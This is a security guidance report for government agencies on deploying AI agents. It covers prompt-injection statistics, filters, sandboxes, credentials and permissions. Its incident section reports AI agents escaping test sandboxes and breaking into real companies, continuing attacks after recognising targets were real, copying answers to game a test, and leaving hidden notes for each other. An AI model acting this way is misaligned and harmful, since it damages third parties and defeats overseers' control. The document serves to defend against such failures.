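| Claude Fable 5.1, computer use (Anthropic) | 14 cases, attacker optimized on those same cases | 200 per case | Off, then probes on | 0.07% of attempts worked in both runs, in 2 cases |
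| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use (VentureBeat) | Attacks through a graphical screen | Up to 200 | Off | 17.8% success at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use (VentureBeat) | Same | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% success by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 37 scenarios, attacks from public competitions | Up to 15 | Off | 1.0% success within 15 attempts |

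No attack succeeded against auto mode, which is a real improvement. A year earlier, that result would have been surprising for a browser agent. But nobody had adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. The sample is also small. Even with no successful attacks in 110 environments, the true failure rate could still be almost 3 percent of such environments.

When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking or biology, Anthropic's product sends the request to an older Claude model. In the tests of the unprotected agent, this happened in about 16 percent of the browser attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. An agency that tests and authorizes one model may therefore have a different model doing part of its work, and should ask the vendor which one.

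An agency can't calculate its exposure to repeated attacks from a single-attempt success rate alone. Against Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt, and the success rate was still below 80 percent after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 86 percent of the time. Presumably attacks almost never worked in some test cases and worked quickly in others. An agency therefore needs a test with many attempts on tasks like its own.

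Benchmark scores also go out of date. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8 percent for the same model, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

The choice of model makes a bigger difference than any of this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's December results, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Gray Swan publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private so that developers can't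 train on them.

An agency might well prefer an open model because it can run one on its own machines and keep its data there. It then has to supply the protections that a commercial vendor would otherwise build in. OMB's documentation rules for vendors exempt free open-source models, so the agency may also get no paperwork showing that those protections are missing.

### Training the model to rank instructions

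Developers train models to prioritize some sources of text over others. The developer's rules come first, then the instructions of the organization that deploys the model, then the user's request. Text from web pages and tools should carry no authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organizations arrange an agent's context in such a hierarchy.

The training works very well against users who try to override the rules themselves, but less well against planted text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks from an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained for the purpose. In OpenAI's indirect tests, 3.77 percent of attacks succeeded. These rates are averages over attempts in test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real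 use. The gap between direct and indirect attacks remained in OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it safer. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained one version on the 7,132 successful attacks from the first tool and another on the 4,282 from the second. They tested both versions with three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for being easy to attack. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection fell for attacks on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The sample is small, but the larger collection gave worse results in three of the team's four setups. According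 to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the researchers' explanation is that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. The number of attacks a vendor trained against is therefore weak evidence of security unless the vendor also reports how many kinds there were.

The same team had better results when it rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request before taking it. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the hard cases.

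Training cannot fully prevent an agent from acting on malicious requests, because much government work consists of carrying out requests made in letters. When a veteran writes to report a new address, the clerk wants the agent to act on the letter, so an agent that ignored every request in incoming mail would be useless. The agent has to decide which requests are legitimate, and a forged letter with a believable change of address contains nothing that looks like an attack on an AI system.

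### Filtering what comes in

A filter inspects a page or message before the model reads it. The simplest filters block known phrases. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Better filters use a second model to judge whether a passage looks like a planted instruction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines filters with spotlighting, which marks outside text so the main model can tell it apart. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends filters, but says input controls only partially mitigate the risk.

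Filters catch many crude and recycled attacks using few resources. But developers usually test them on a fixed set of known attacks, while a real attacker can change the text until it gets past the filter. Filters that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, and cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past defenses against prompt injection.

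In Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan trained a stronger attacking program on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without probes, 57 percent of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, all of them through the older backup model. With probes, 13 percent succeeded, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it trained on the same scenarios it was scored on. Even so, an agency that expects a determined opponent should give more weight to the number of scenarios in which the attacker got through than to the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

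A filter can also do damage. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags. In one of the university team's tests, it blocked slightly more attacks than the team's own method, but the agent using it finished the user's real task only 16 percent of the time. At a public agency, a false alarm could remove a citizen's comment from the record that officials see. A sensible filter would send flagged documents to a person, who would need time to read them.

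### Restricting the browser

Because some attacks will get past the model, the remaining controls limit what the browser can do afterwards. Most of these controls are ordinary settings.

**Logged-out or read-only browsing.** An agent that browses without signing in can't read an employee's email or submit a form in the employee's name. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, told the October event that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles". If the harness also blocks forms, uploads and downloads, a planted instruction can make the agent do little. This probably gives the most protection for the least effort, and it suits most research tasks because they need no login.

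Read-only browsing does not stop hidden text from influencing the agent's answer. The term "read-only" is also a little misleading, because opening an ordinary link on a carelessly built site can confirm an order or cancel a subscription.

**Domain allowlists.** An allowlist of websites keeps the agent from visiting pages an attacker has set up or sending data to them. Permitted sites can still contain malicious instructions. An agency might reasonably allow every federal website, for example, but Regulations.gov publishes comments and attachments from the public. Anthropic notes that ads, embedded documents and scripts can also carry malicious instructions. These often come from a domain other than the one in the address bar, so the harness has to check those requests and any redirects too.

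Allowlists also become outdated, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an outdated list may let an agent reach things it shouldn't. A short list doesn't suit an agent that must search widely, and a browser allowlist doesn't stop instructions that arrive by email.

**Separate profiles without stored credentials.** A browser profile holds saved passwords, cookies and signed-in sessions. If an agent uses an employee's everyday profile, an attacker who steers the agent may be able to reach all of these. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, into bypassing their safeguards. If the harness creates a fresh profile for each task and deletes it afterwards, the profile has no saved passwords to steal.

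It doesn't protect a login that the task itself requires, or data already in the agent's context. Browser extensions are another gap. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a malicious extension could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge and other browsers, so the agent's profile should have only extensions the agency has approved. Deleting a profile also doesn't erase any memory the agent itself keeps. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that poisoned memory was among four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

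None of these restrictions helps much if the agent must read a stranger's letter and then change a record in the same session. An agent that does both needs a design that prevents untrusted text from determining its actions.

### False pages and revealing searches

Browsing agents can also fail when a page contains no hidden instructions. An agent can read a page that is out of date, satirical or wrong and report its contents as fact. Someone who wants to mislead an agency can publish a false page and wait for an agent to find it. Filters and instruction ranking won't catch these pages, because they contain no instructions.

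The model also makes errors of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent with search tools may still answer from what the model learned in training, often without making this clear. In 2025 OpenAI tested its ChatGPT agent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and counted about 8 percent of the answers as false even though the agent could browse. Some of those answers may have been right and the answer key wrong, since OpenAI found cases where the agent's more thorough research pointed to possible mistakes in Wikipedia. Newer models probably do better, but an agency can't tell from a general test how often an agent will misidentify a trucking company's owner.

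The allied guidance recommends that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, but this helps only if someone opens the links. For a fact that will affect a person's benefits or a company's license, the agency could require a match with an official register, which takes longer to check but is much harder to fake.

An attacker can also leak data from an agent's context by planting an instruction that tells the agent to open a web address containing that data. Researchers found a flaw of this general kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross reports that it let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

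Agents can also leak data in a more ordinary way, without an attacker. An agent doing a thorough search may paste a person's name, birth date and diagnosis into a public search engine because that is the most specific query available. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said at the October event that personal and law enforcement information must not leave agency networks through the use of AI. Software that scans outgoing traffic can block a Social Security number because it has a fixed format, but it will have much more trouble catching a sentence that identifies someone by their job, town and illness.

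Even a search that contains no personal data can reveal what an agency is investigating. If an investigator's AI agent repeatedly visits one company's website from a federal network, the company can see from its logs that the government is interested in it. Agencies that do this kind of work already have ways for employees to browse anonymously, and their AI agents should have to use them too.

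## Code execution: isolating the programs an agent runs

Once an agent can run code, a list of approved tools no longer limits what it can do. If an agency leaves email off the list, the agent can write its own email program in a few lines, so the agency has to enforce the limits on the machine where the programs run.

Agents sometimes improvise tools from access they already have. In May 2026, during training at OpenAI, agents that had no approved way to communicate began leaving notes for one another in a service meant for installing software. According to OpenAI, they didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the company had given them a shared account that could upload files.

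Agencies still have good reason to let agents run code. A model that reads thousands of payment records one by one will probably miss some duplicates, while a short program can compare them all exactly, and staff can inspect the program afterwards.

### What happens to one script

Suppose an analyst at the Transportation Department gives an agent a spreadsheet of 40,000 grant payments and asks it to find duplicates. The model generates a program in a tool call. The harness copies the program and the spreadsheet into the sandbox and starts the program, which compares the payments and writes a list of likely duplicates to a new file. The harness then returns the list, or an error message, to the model. After an error, the model usually generates a corrected program for the harness to run.

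The program needs very little to do this job, and the sandbox should refuse everything else.

| What the sandbox limits | What this script needs | What can happen without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A copy of one spreadsheet and an empty folder for results | A mistaken delete command wipes the analyst's shared drive |
| Processes | One program without administrator rights | The script starts other programs or interferes with those already running |
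| Network | Nothing | The script sends the payment data to an outside server |
| Credentials | Nothing | The script finds a saved password and uses it on another system |
| Computing time | A few seconds, with caps on memory and disk space | A faulty loop runs all weekend and slows down other work |
| Anything that outlasts the session | The results file | A background program or scheduled job keeps running after the task ends |

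Developers often store credentials in configuration files or in settings that every program on a machine can read, so it is easy to leave them in a sandbox by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organizations that test its unreleased models to keep API keys outside the sandbox. If a script must call another service, the harness can add the key after the request leaves the sandbox.

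The results file can also be unsafe, because a spreadsheet can contain formulas or small programs that run when the analyst opens it. The harness can reduce this risk by returning the results as plain text.

### Containers, virtual machines and single-use environments

The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. A container is a set of programs that the kernel keeps apart from the rest of the machine, with a separate view of its files and network. Containers start almost instantly and use few resources, which suits an agent that runs hundreds of short scripts. They protect well against accidents, such as a script that deletes the wrong folder. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw could take over the machine and every container on it.

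A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To escape, a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that simulates the hardware, which usually has fewer openings. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, though stripped-down "micro VMs" narrow the gap. Containers inside the same virtual machine still share a kernel.

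OpenAI's test environment used containers. OpenAI reports that on July 9, 2026, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Ten days later, other agents used a recently disclosed kernel flaw to take over an underlying machine. OpenAI then required every job in that environment to run in a micro VM.

Virtual machines can fail too. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported a flaw that could have let a user of Meta's Muse reach sensitive internal databases.

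Fast patching is important because the kernel flaw was already public. One criterion in CISA's June directive is whether vulnerable software is exposed to the internet. An agency should treat the kernel as exposed even on a machine that only hosts sandboxes, because the agent may be running code there that a stranger's web page influenced.

A single-use environment can be a container or a virtual machine. The harness creates it from a clean copy for one task and destroys it afterwards, which removes hidden files and background programs and keeps one person's records out of the next person's task. Destroying the environment doesn't undo harm a program did during the task, or erase what the program stored elsewhere. OpenAI created a separate container for each run, but the agents' notes survived because they were in the shared software service. An agency that uses single-use sandboxes therefore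 has to check every service the sandboxes share.

A single-use virtual machine without a network connection is a sensible default for running code from an agent that reads outside material. A container may be enough for a script that handles only trusted data and cannot access any credentials.

### Controlling what leaves the sandbox

Many jobs need a network connection, perhaps to fetch data from another agency. Engineers can remove the sandbox's direct route to the internet and send its traffic through an outbound gateway, a server that checks each destination against an allowlist and keeps a log. The gateway must be outside the sandbox so that the agent's programs can't change its rules. NIST, the NSA and CISA also recommend a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway in the practices they published in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

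A program can still send data out through a permitted site. Suppose an agency allows a code-sharing site so that its agent can download from it. The site also accepts uploads, so a program could post the payment file to a stranger's account, and a gateway that checks only the site's name would let it through. The agency can reduce this risk by allowing only downloads from named accounts and capping the size of requests. Some risk remains, because the program chooses some of the text in each download request and could include data in it.

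The gateway is also software, with flaws of its own. In its first account of the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said the sandbox's only permitted network route was to an internal service that fetched software from public registries. When an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, the network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the permitted service.

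An agency should therefore treat anything on its allowlist as part of the sandbox's security boundary, and keep each item simple. A read-only folder of approved files gives an attacker much less to exploit than a live service with accounts, uploads and its own internet connection.

### Packages the agent downloads

A package is code that programmers publish for others to use, usually on a public registry. Installing one can run its code immediately, with whatever access the sandbox allows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents and tools that load new packages as they work increase a system's exposure to untrusted code. A human programmer can also install untrusted code by mistake, but an agent may install several packages in a minute while nobody is watching.

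Malicious packages can spread quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test incident in which a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. In the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed the package, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs packages to scan them for malware.

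The allied guidance recommends a trusted registry of outside components and an allowlist of approved tools and versions. An agency can do this by keeping its own copies of packages that staff have checked and letting the sandbox install only those. Approving exact versions matters because an attacker who takes over a trusted package can hide malicious code in its next release.

An agency could also hold every new release for a week, which would have kept out the package that Claude published. But the wait would delay security fixes too, some of which now have a three-day federal deadline, so the agency would need a quick way to approve those fixes.

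The agency's own store of packages also needs protection. The agents at OpenAI replaced a trusted item in the software service's cache with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the replacement, and later removed the service from the environment. For routine work, engineers can install the necessary packages when they build the sandbox, so the agent doesn't have to download anything.

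### From the sandbox into production

A sandbox protects other systems from a program only while the program stays inside it. The IRS, for example, uses AI to rewrite 60-year-old code and aims to eventually run the new code on real tax records, with real authority.

The safest way to put an agent's code changes into production resembles the process careful software teams already use. The agent submits its change to a separate copy of the source code. Automated tools test the change and scan it for known weaknesses, and then someone who understands the system reviews it. A separate release system, with credentials the agent can't use, installs the approved version for a small group of users first and keeps the old version ready to restore. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several parts of this process, including sandbox tests before production, separation of duties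 and a way to roll back.

The agent shouldn't be able to approve its own change or edit the release scripts. A release script runs with the release system's authority, so an agent that can rewrite the script has that authority too. These restrictions would help prevent accidents like the outage attributed to Amazon's Kiro, which could delete a live service without anyone's approval.

Passing tests doesn't prove that an agent did the work properly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its submission and received a high score. An agency should keep at least some of its tests where the agent can't read or change them.

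### The containment failures of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into outside organizations. In these tests, a company has its model attack practice systems to learn what the model can do. Some of the break-ins had happened months before the companies acknowledged them.

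In the largest case, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking test, and began looking for the answers elsewhere. Between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services.

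Agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

OpenAI ran these tests without most of the safeguards on its products. It left out the classifiers that block hacking, the standing instructions its products use, and a second model that reviews risky actions. It also wasn't running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. An internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled the next security incident, in early July, didn't grasp how serious this was.

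The Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents had a simpler cause. All three companies used test environments from a firm called Irregular, and a configuration error left the internet accessible. Irregular said the Meta case was not a "sandbox escape", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Only OpenAI's agents broke through a working barrier, although news reports often call all these cases escapes.

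Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents in July. It later found a fourth, from January, bringing the number of runs involved to seven. In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, used credentials stolen from the security company's scanner to go further into that company's systems.

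An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the system as real. It may have stopped by luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points within the same test, it usually continued the attack.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it mostly blamed its operations, because its prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. It later also faulted the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a task. The prompts hadn't told the models which systems were off limits. Nobody had checked that the network was closed or monitored the runs live, and the usual misuse classifiers were off. In August Anthropic said it had largely relied on a single layer of defense.

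Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May. The model cracked a password in one case and used login details it had found in public repositories in the other two. Google told the Wall Street Journal that the model stopped each time it recognized that the service was real, and that it saw no need for public disclosure because the break-ins had done no harm. Google didn't name the model or the companies, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

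Meta has given the least detail. It confirmed that a model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing*.

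### What these cases mean for agencies

Nobody can use these incidents to calculate how often an agency's agent would break out of a sandbox, because the companies had told the models to hack, removed many safeguards and run the tests thousands of times. Some tasks may also have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes during the incident.

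Ordinary use is probably much safer. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, but their tests differ greatly from a task like finding duplicate payments.

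On May 8, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to break into the software service to get them. The agent wasn't a finished product with the usual safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents do this. But it shows that an agent can try to hack a service without being told to. Agents working for agencies will often face similar obstacles, such as dead links and missing attachments.

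They can reduce this risk with little effort. Anthropic wants its partners to confirm that the task is possible before a test begins. It also advises them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to be false. An agency can do the same, and tell the agent to stop and report when it can't finish.

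The risk also depends on which product an agency uses. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and those in auto mode would have blocked two. An agency that uses a model with reduced safeguards for cyber defense is working under conditions much closer to those in these tests.

The incidents are stronger evidence about sandboxes than about how agents normally behave. Capable agents found previously unknown flaws at OpenAI and a connection that Irregular had left open by mistake. An attacker who steers an agency's agent might be able to use the same skills. An agency should therefore test from inside the sandbox that forbidden connections fail, before the agent starts work and after every change to the setup. Anthropic goes further and asks its partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without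 internet access.

Even a perfect sandbox restricts only the programs that run inside it. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If the harness holds credentials for a payments system, the agent can change someone's bank details with a tool call, without running any code.

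## API access: agent identity, credentials and permissions

When an agent sends a payments system a request to change a veteran's address, the system receives only a short message from a program. It has no other information about the clerk who started the task or the letter that prompted the change, so the harness must include enough in the message for the system to establish who is making the request, on whose behalf, and with what permission.

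Engineers treat this as two jobs. Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorization decides whether that sender may do what it asks.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the clerk has asked the agent to correct the address on one veteran's file. In a well-built system, the call would go roughly like this:

1. The clerk signs in, and the harness opens a task tied to that clerk and that file.
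2. The harness proves the agent's identity to an authorization server, which issues permissions, by signing a message with a secret key that belongs to this agent alone.
3. The authorization server issues a token, a small signed piece of data. The token names the agent, the clerk, the payments system, the file and the permitted operation, and it expires in five minutes.
4. The model generates the tool call, and the harness attaches the token to it.
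5. The payments system checks that the signature is genuine, that the token is still valid, and that the server issued it for this system. It then checks that the request matches the permission and that the clerk may still change that file.
6. The payments system corrects the address and logs both the agent's name and the clerk's.

The token never enters the model's context, so an attacker's planted instruction can't get the model to copy it into an email.

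Many deployments do much less. A developer pastes an API key, in effect a password for programs, into a configuration file, and the harness sends it with every call. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, points out that such a key doesn't prove who is calling, because anyone who has it can use it. The key also tends to give access to everything the service offers.

### Why shared accounts and borrowed logins fail

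A common shortcut is to run several agents under a single service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The account needs every permission that any of the agents needs, so if one of five agents issues refunds, the other four can too. The log shows the same name whichever agent acted. If one agent misbehaves, the agency can't disable the account without also cutting off the other four.

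Another shortcut is to let the agent use an employee's login. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules this out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). The agent would have all of the employee's access, and nobody could tell its actions from the employee's. If forty bank accounts changed overnight under a clerk's name, the clerk could say the agent did it, and the agency could not prove otherwise.

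Agencies also give employees more access than they use on a normal day, trusting them not to abuse it. A benefits clerk may be able to open thousands of files, but training, conscience and fear of being fired keep most clerks from looking up their neighbors. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, similarly writes in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that an employee may recognize that a permitted action falls outside their job, but an organization can't assume that an agent will.

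Existing federal rules don't settle whether an agent should have its own permissions or use those of the employee it works for. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

### The rule for delegated authority

An agent has delegated authority when it acts for someone who asked it to. Thakker's rule is that the agent may then do only what both it and that person are allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting access further, to the exact records, operations and time that a task needs, and checking it at every request. Together these give a three-part rule. A call goes through only if the user's rights, the agent's grant and the current task's scope all permit it at that moment:

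allowed calls = user's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ task's scope

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in every set". For the task of correcting one veteran's address, the rule would work like this:

| Request | Clerk's rights | Agent's grant | Task's scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the address on this veteran's file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Goes through |
| Correct the address on another veteran's file | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
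| Approve a colleague's leave | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Correct this address after the clerk has moved to another office | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The last case shows why permissions should be checked at every call. The clerk still had the right to change the file when the task began, so a system that checked only then would allow the change.

Limiting the agent's access to the files its task requires gives the most protection against prompt injection, since the clerk and the agent may both have access to thousands of files. But this works only if an attacker can't influence the limit. If the model sets the limit after reading a stranger's letter, an instruction in the letter can widen it. Ordinary software should set it from the number of the case the clerk opened, before the agent reads anything from outside. The Australian Signals Directorate also says that agents should not be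 able to change their own privileges.

Setting an agent's permissions in advance is hard when nobody knows what the task will involve. An agent looking for a veteran's missing payment may discover a second file under an earlier surname. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable, but they do not answer the question. One reasonable compromise is to let the agent read files linked to the case but require a new permission before it changes any of them.

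Some agents have no individual user. Thakker gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets for a whole business. It runs under its own identity, can read the queue, and can change only the labels and routing. The rule is harder to apply to an agency's agent that processes incoming mail, because the instructions come from members of the public. The agency could treat the letter writer as the user, which would let a veteran change their own address and nobody else's. How well this protects the files depends on how well the agency verifies who wrote the letter.

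Permission checks do not stop a forged change-of-address letter that names the right veteran if the agency accepts the letter as genuine. The permissions for the clerk, the agent and the task all allow the change, and only the new address is wrong. The agency would need another check, such as writing to the old address before sending money to the new one.

### Stopping the purchasing agent

The allied guidance describes a procurement scenario involving an attack that the rule can prevent. A company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool gains the purchasing agent's broad access, which makes that agent a confused deputy.

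Suppose the minor tool looks up delivery dates. An employee who can read contracts but can't approve payments asks the agent when office chairs will arrive. The tool returns a date and an instruction to approve an $80,000 invoice, and the model generates a call that approves it.

In the original scenario, the finance system would recognize the agent, find that it may approve payments, and pay. Under the three-part rule, the system would refuse because the employee has no right to make the payment, even though the agent's grant permits the call for its invoice work on other days. If a finance manager had asked about the chairs instead, the manager's rights would permit the payment, but the system would still refuse because the task only covers reading one contract.

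The attacker might also steal the agent's token and make calls directly. This is easy if the harness passes the token to the tool. Thakker warns that forwarding a caller's token "turns every hop into a place to steal it". If the tool instead has its own identity and a token with narrow permissions, an attacker who takes over the tool can look up delivery dates and little else.

The rule helps less when the task really is to pay that supplier. A compromised tool could give the agent the attacker's bank account number, and the payment would still be within all three limits. The finance system could catch this by comparing the number with the one on the signed contract and requiring a person to approve any new account.

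According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST considers no single control sufficient to stop a confused deputy, which takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. Policy separation keeps the rules about what an agent may do apart from the model's choice of what to try. Deterministic access decisions are made by an ordinary program that gives the same answer to the same request, however persuasive the text that prompted it.

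### Identities and tokens

The Australian Signals Directorate says each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, which in practice means a pair of linked keys. The harness signs messages with the private key, and other systems verify the signatures with the public key, so the private key never has to leave the agent's machine.

The guidance also recommends attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected code. Attestation can detect that someone has replaced the harness, but it can't detect a prompt injection, which changes the text in the model's context, not the code.

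Booth and colleagues propose building on standards that many organizations already use. One is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about a program, such as the machine it runs on and the account it runs under, then issues it a short-lived certificate. The developer therefore doesn't have to store an initial password in a configuration file for the program to prove its identity.

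The other main standard is OAuth 2.0, which lets a person authorize a program to act for them without giving it their password. The person signs in with an authorization server, which gives the program a token for a list of permissions called scopes. An agency would often need both standards, because SPIFFE can establish which program is calling, while OAuth covers what the program may do and for whom.

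OAuth doesn't guarantee narrow access, since a scope might be as broad as "read and write all contacts". NIST notes that such coarse permissions led to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which supports much finer ones. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the details of a permission along a chain of agents so that each handover can narrow it.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use one. For further protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the sender to sign each request with a private key that matches the token, so the token alone is useless. In September 2026, NIST finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

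Short-lived access tokens can also provide less security than they seem to. Many programs keep a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Thakker describes a refresh token stored beside the agent as effectively a long-lived secret.

He recommends that a proxy, a separate program between the agent and the service, obtain a short-lived credential for each call and attach it to the outgoing request, so that the agent has no credential to leak. But a proxy that attaches credentials to any request the agent makes is a confused deputy, so it must also check where each request is going and whether the agent is permitted to make it.

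### The registry and the central policy check

A registry is a list of the agents an organization has approved, with each one's key and role. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The registry should also name someone responsible for each agent, so that security staff know whom to call.

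Keeping the list complete may be the hardest part. Desai says a developer can create, change and delete an agent inside a business application without involving whoever manages accounts. Pentagon personnel built more than 100,000 agents within months, so a manually updated list there would be out of date almost immediately. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for automatically creating and revoking identities across many systems.

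They also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. A temporary identity leaves less for an attacker to steal, but investigators may find it harder to connect a month of suspicious activity to one agent. An agency could keep a permanent registry entry for each agent and issue temporary credentials under it.

The last main component of the allied guidance is a central policy decision point, a service that other systems check with before they act on a request. The payments system would send it details of the agent, the clerk, the task and the proposed change, and the service would approve or deny the request. If staff revoke an agent's access there, every connected system refuses the agent's next call. Without a central service, staff would have to find and change the agent's permissions in each system, and would probably miss some.

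### Where NIST's identity project stands

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples of security designs using commercial products, published the February concept paper. The paper was more a request for ideas than a set of instructions, and it drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

The center has since published its August post on bad practices and, in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, an agent should be an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. It should also leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

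The center plans to test example systems in its laboratory and publish a practice guide detailing how it built them, though none of this work binds agencies. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and the center still invites feedback. Galluzzo's November conference session described the demonstration as a planned project.

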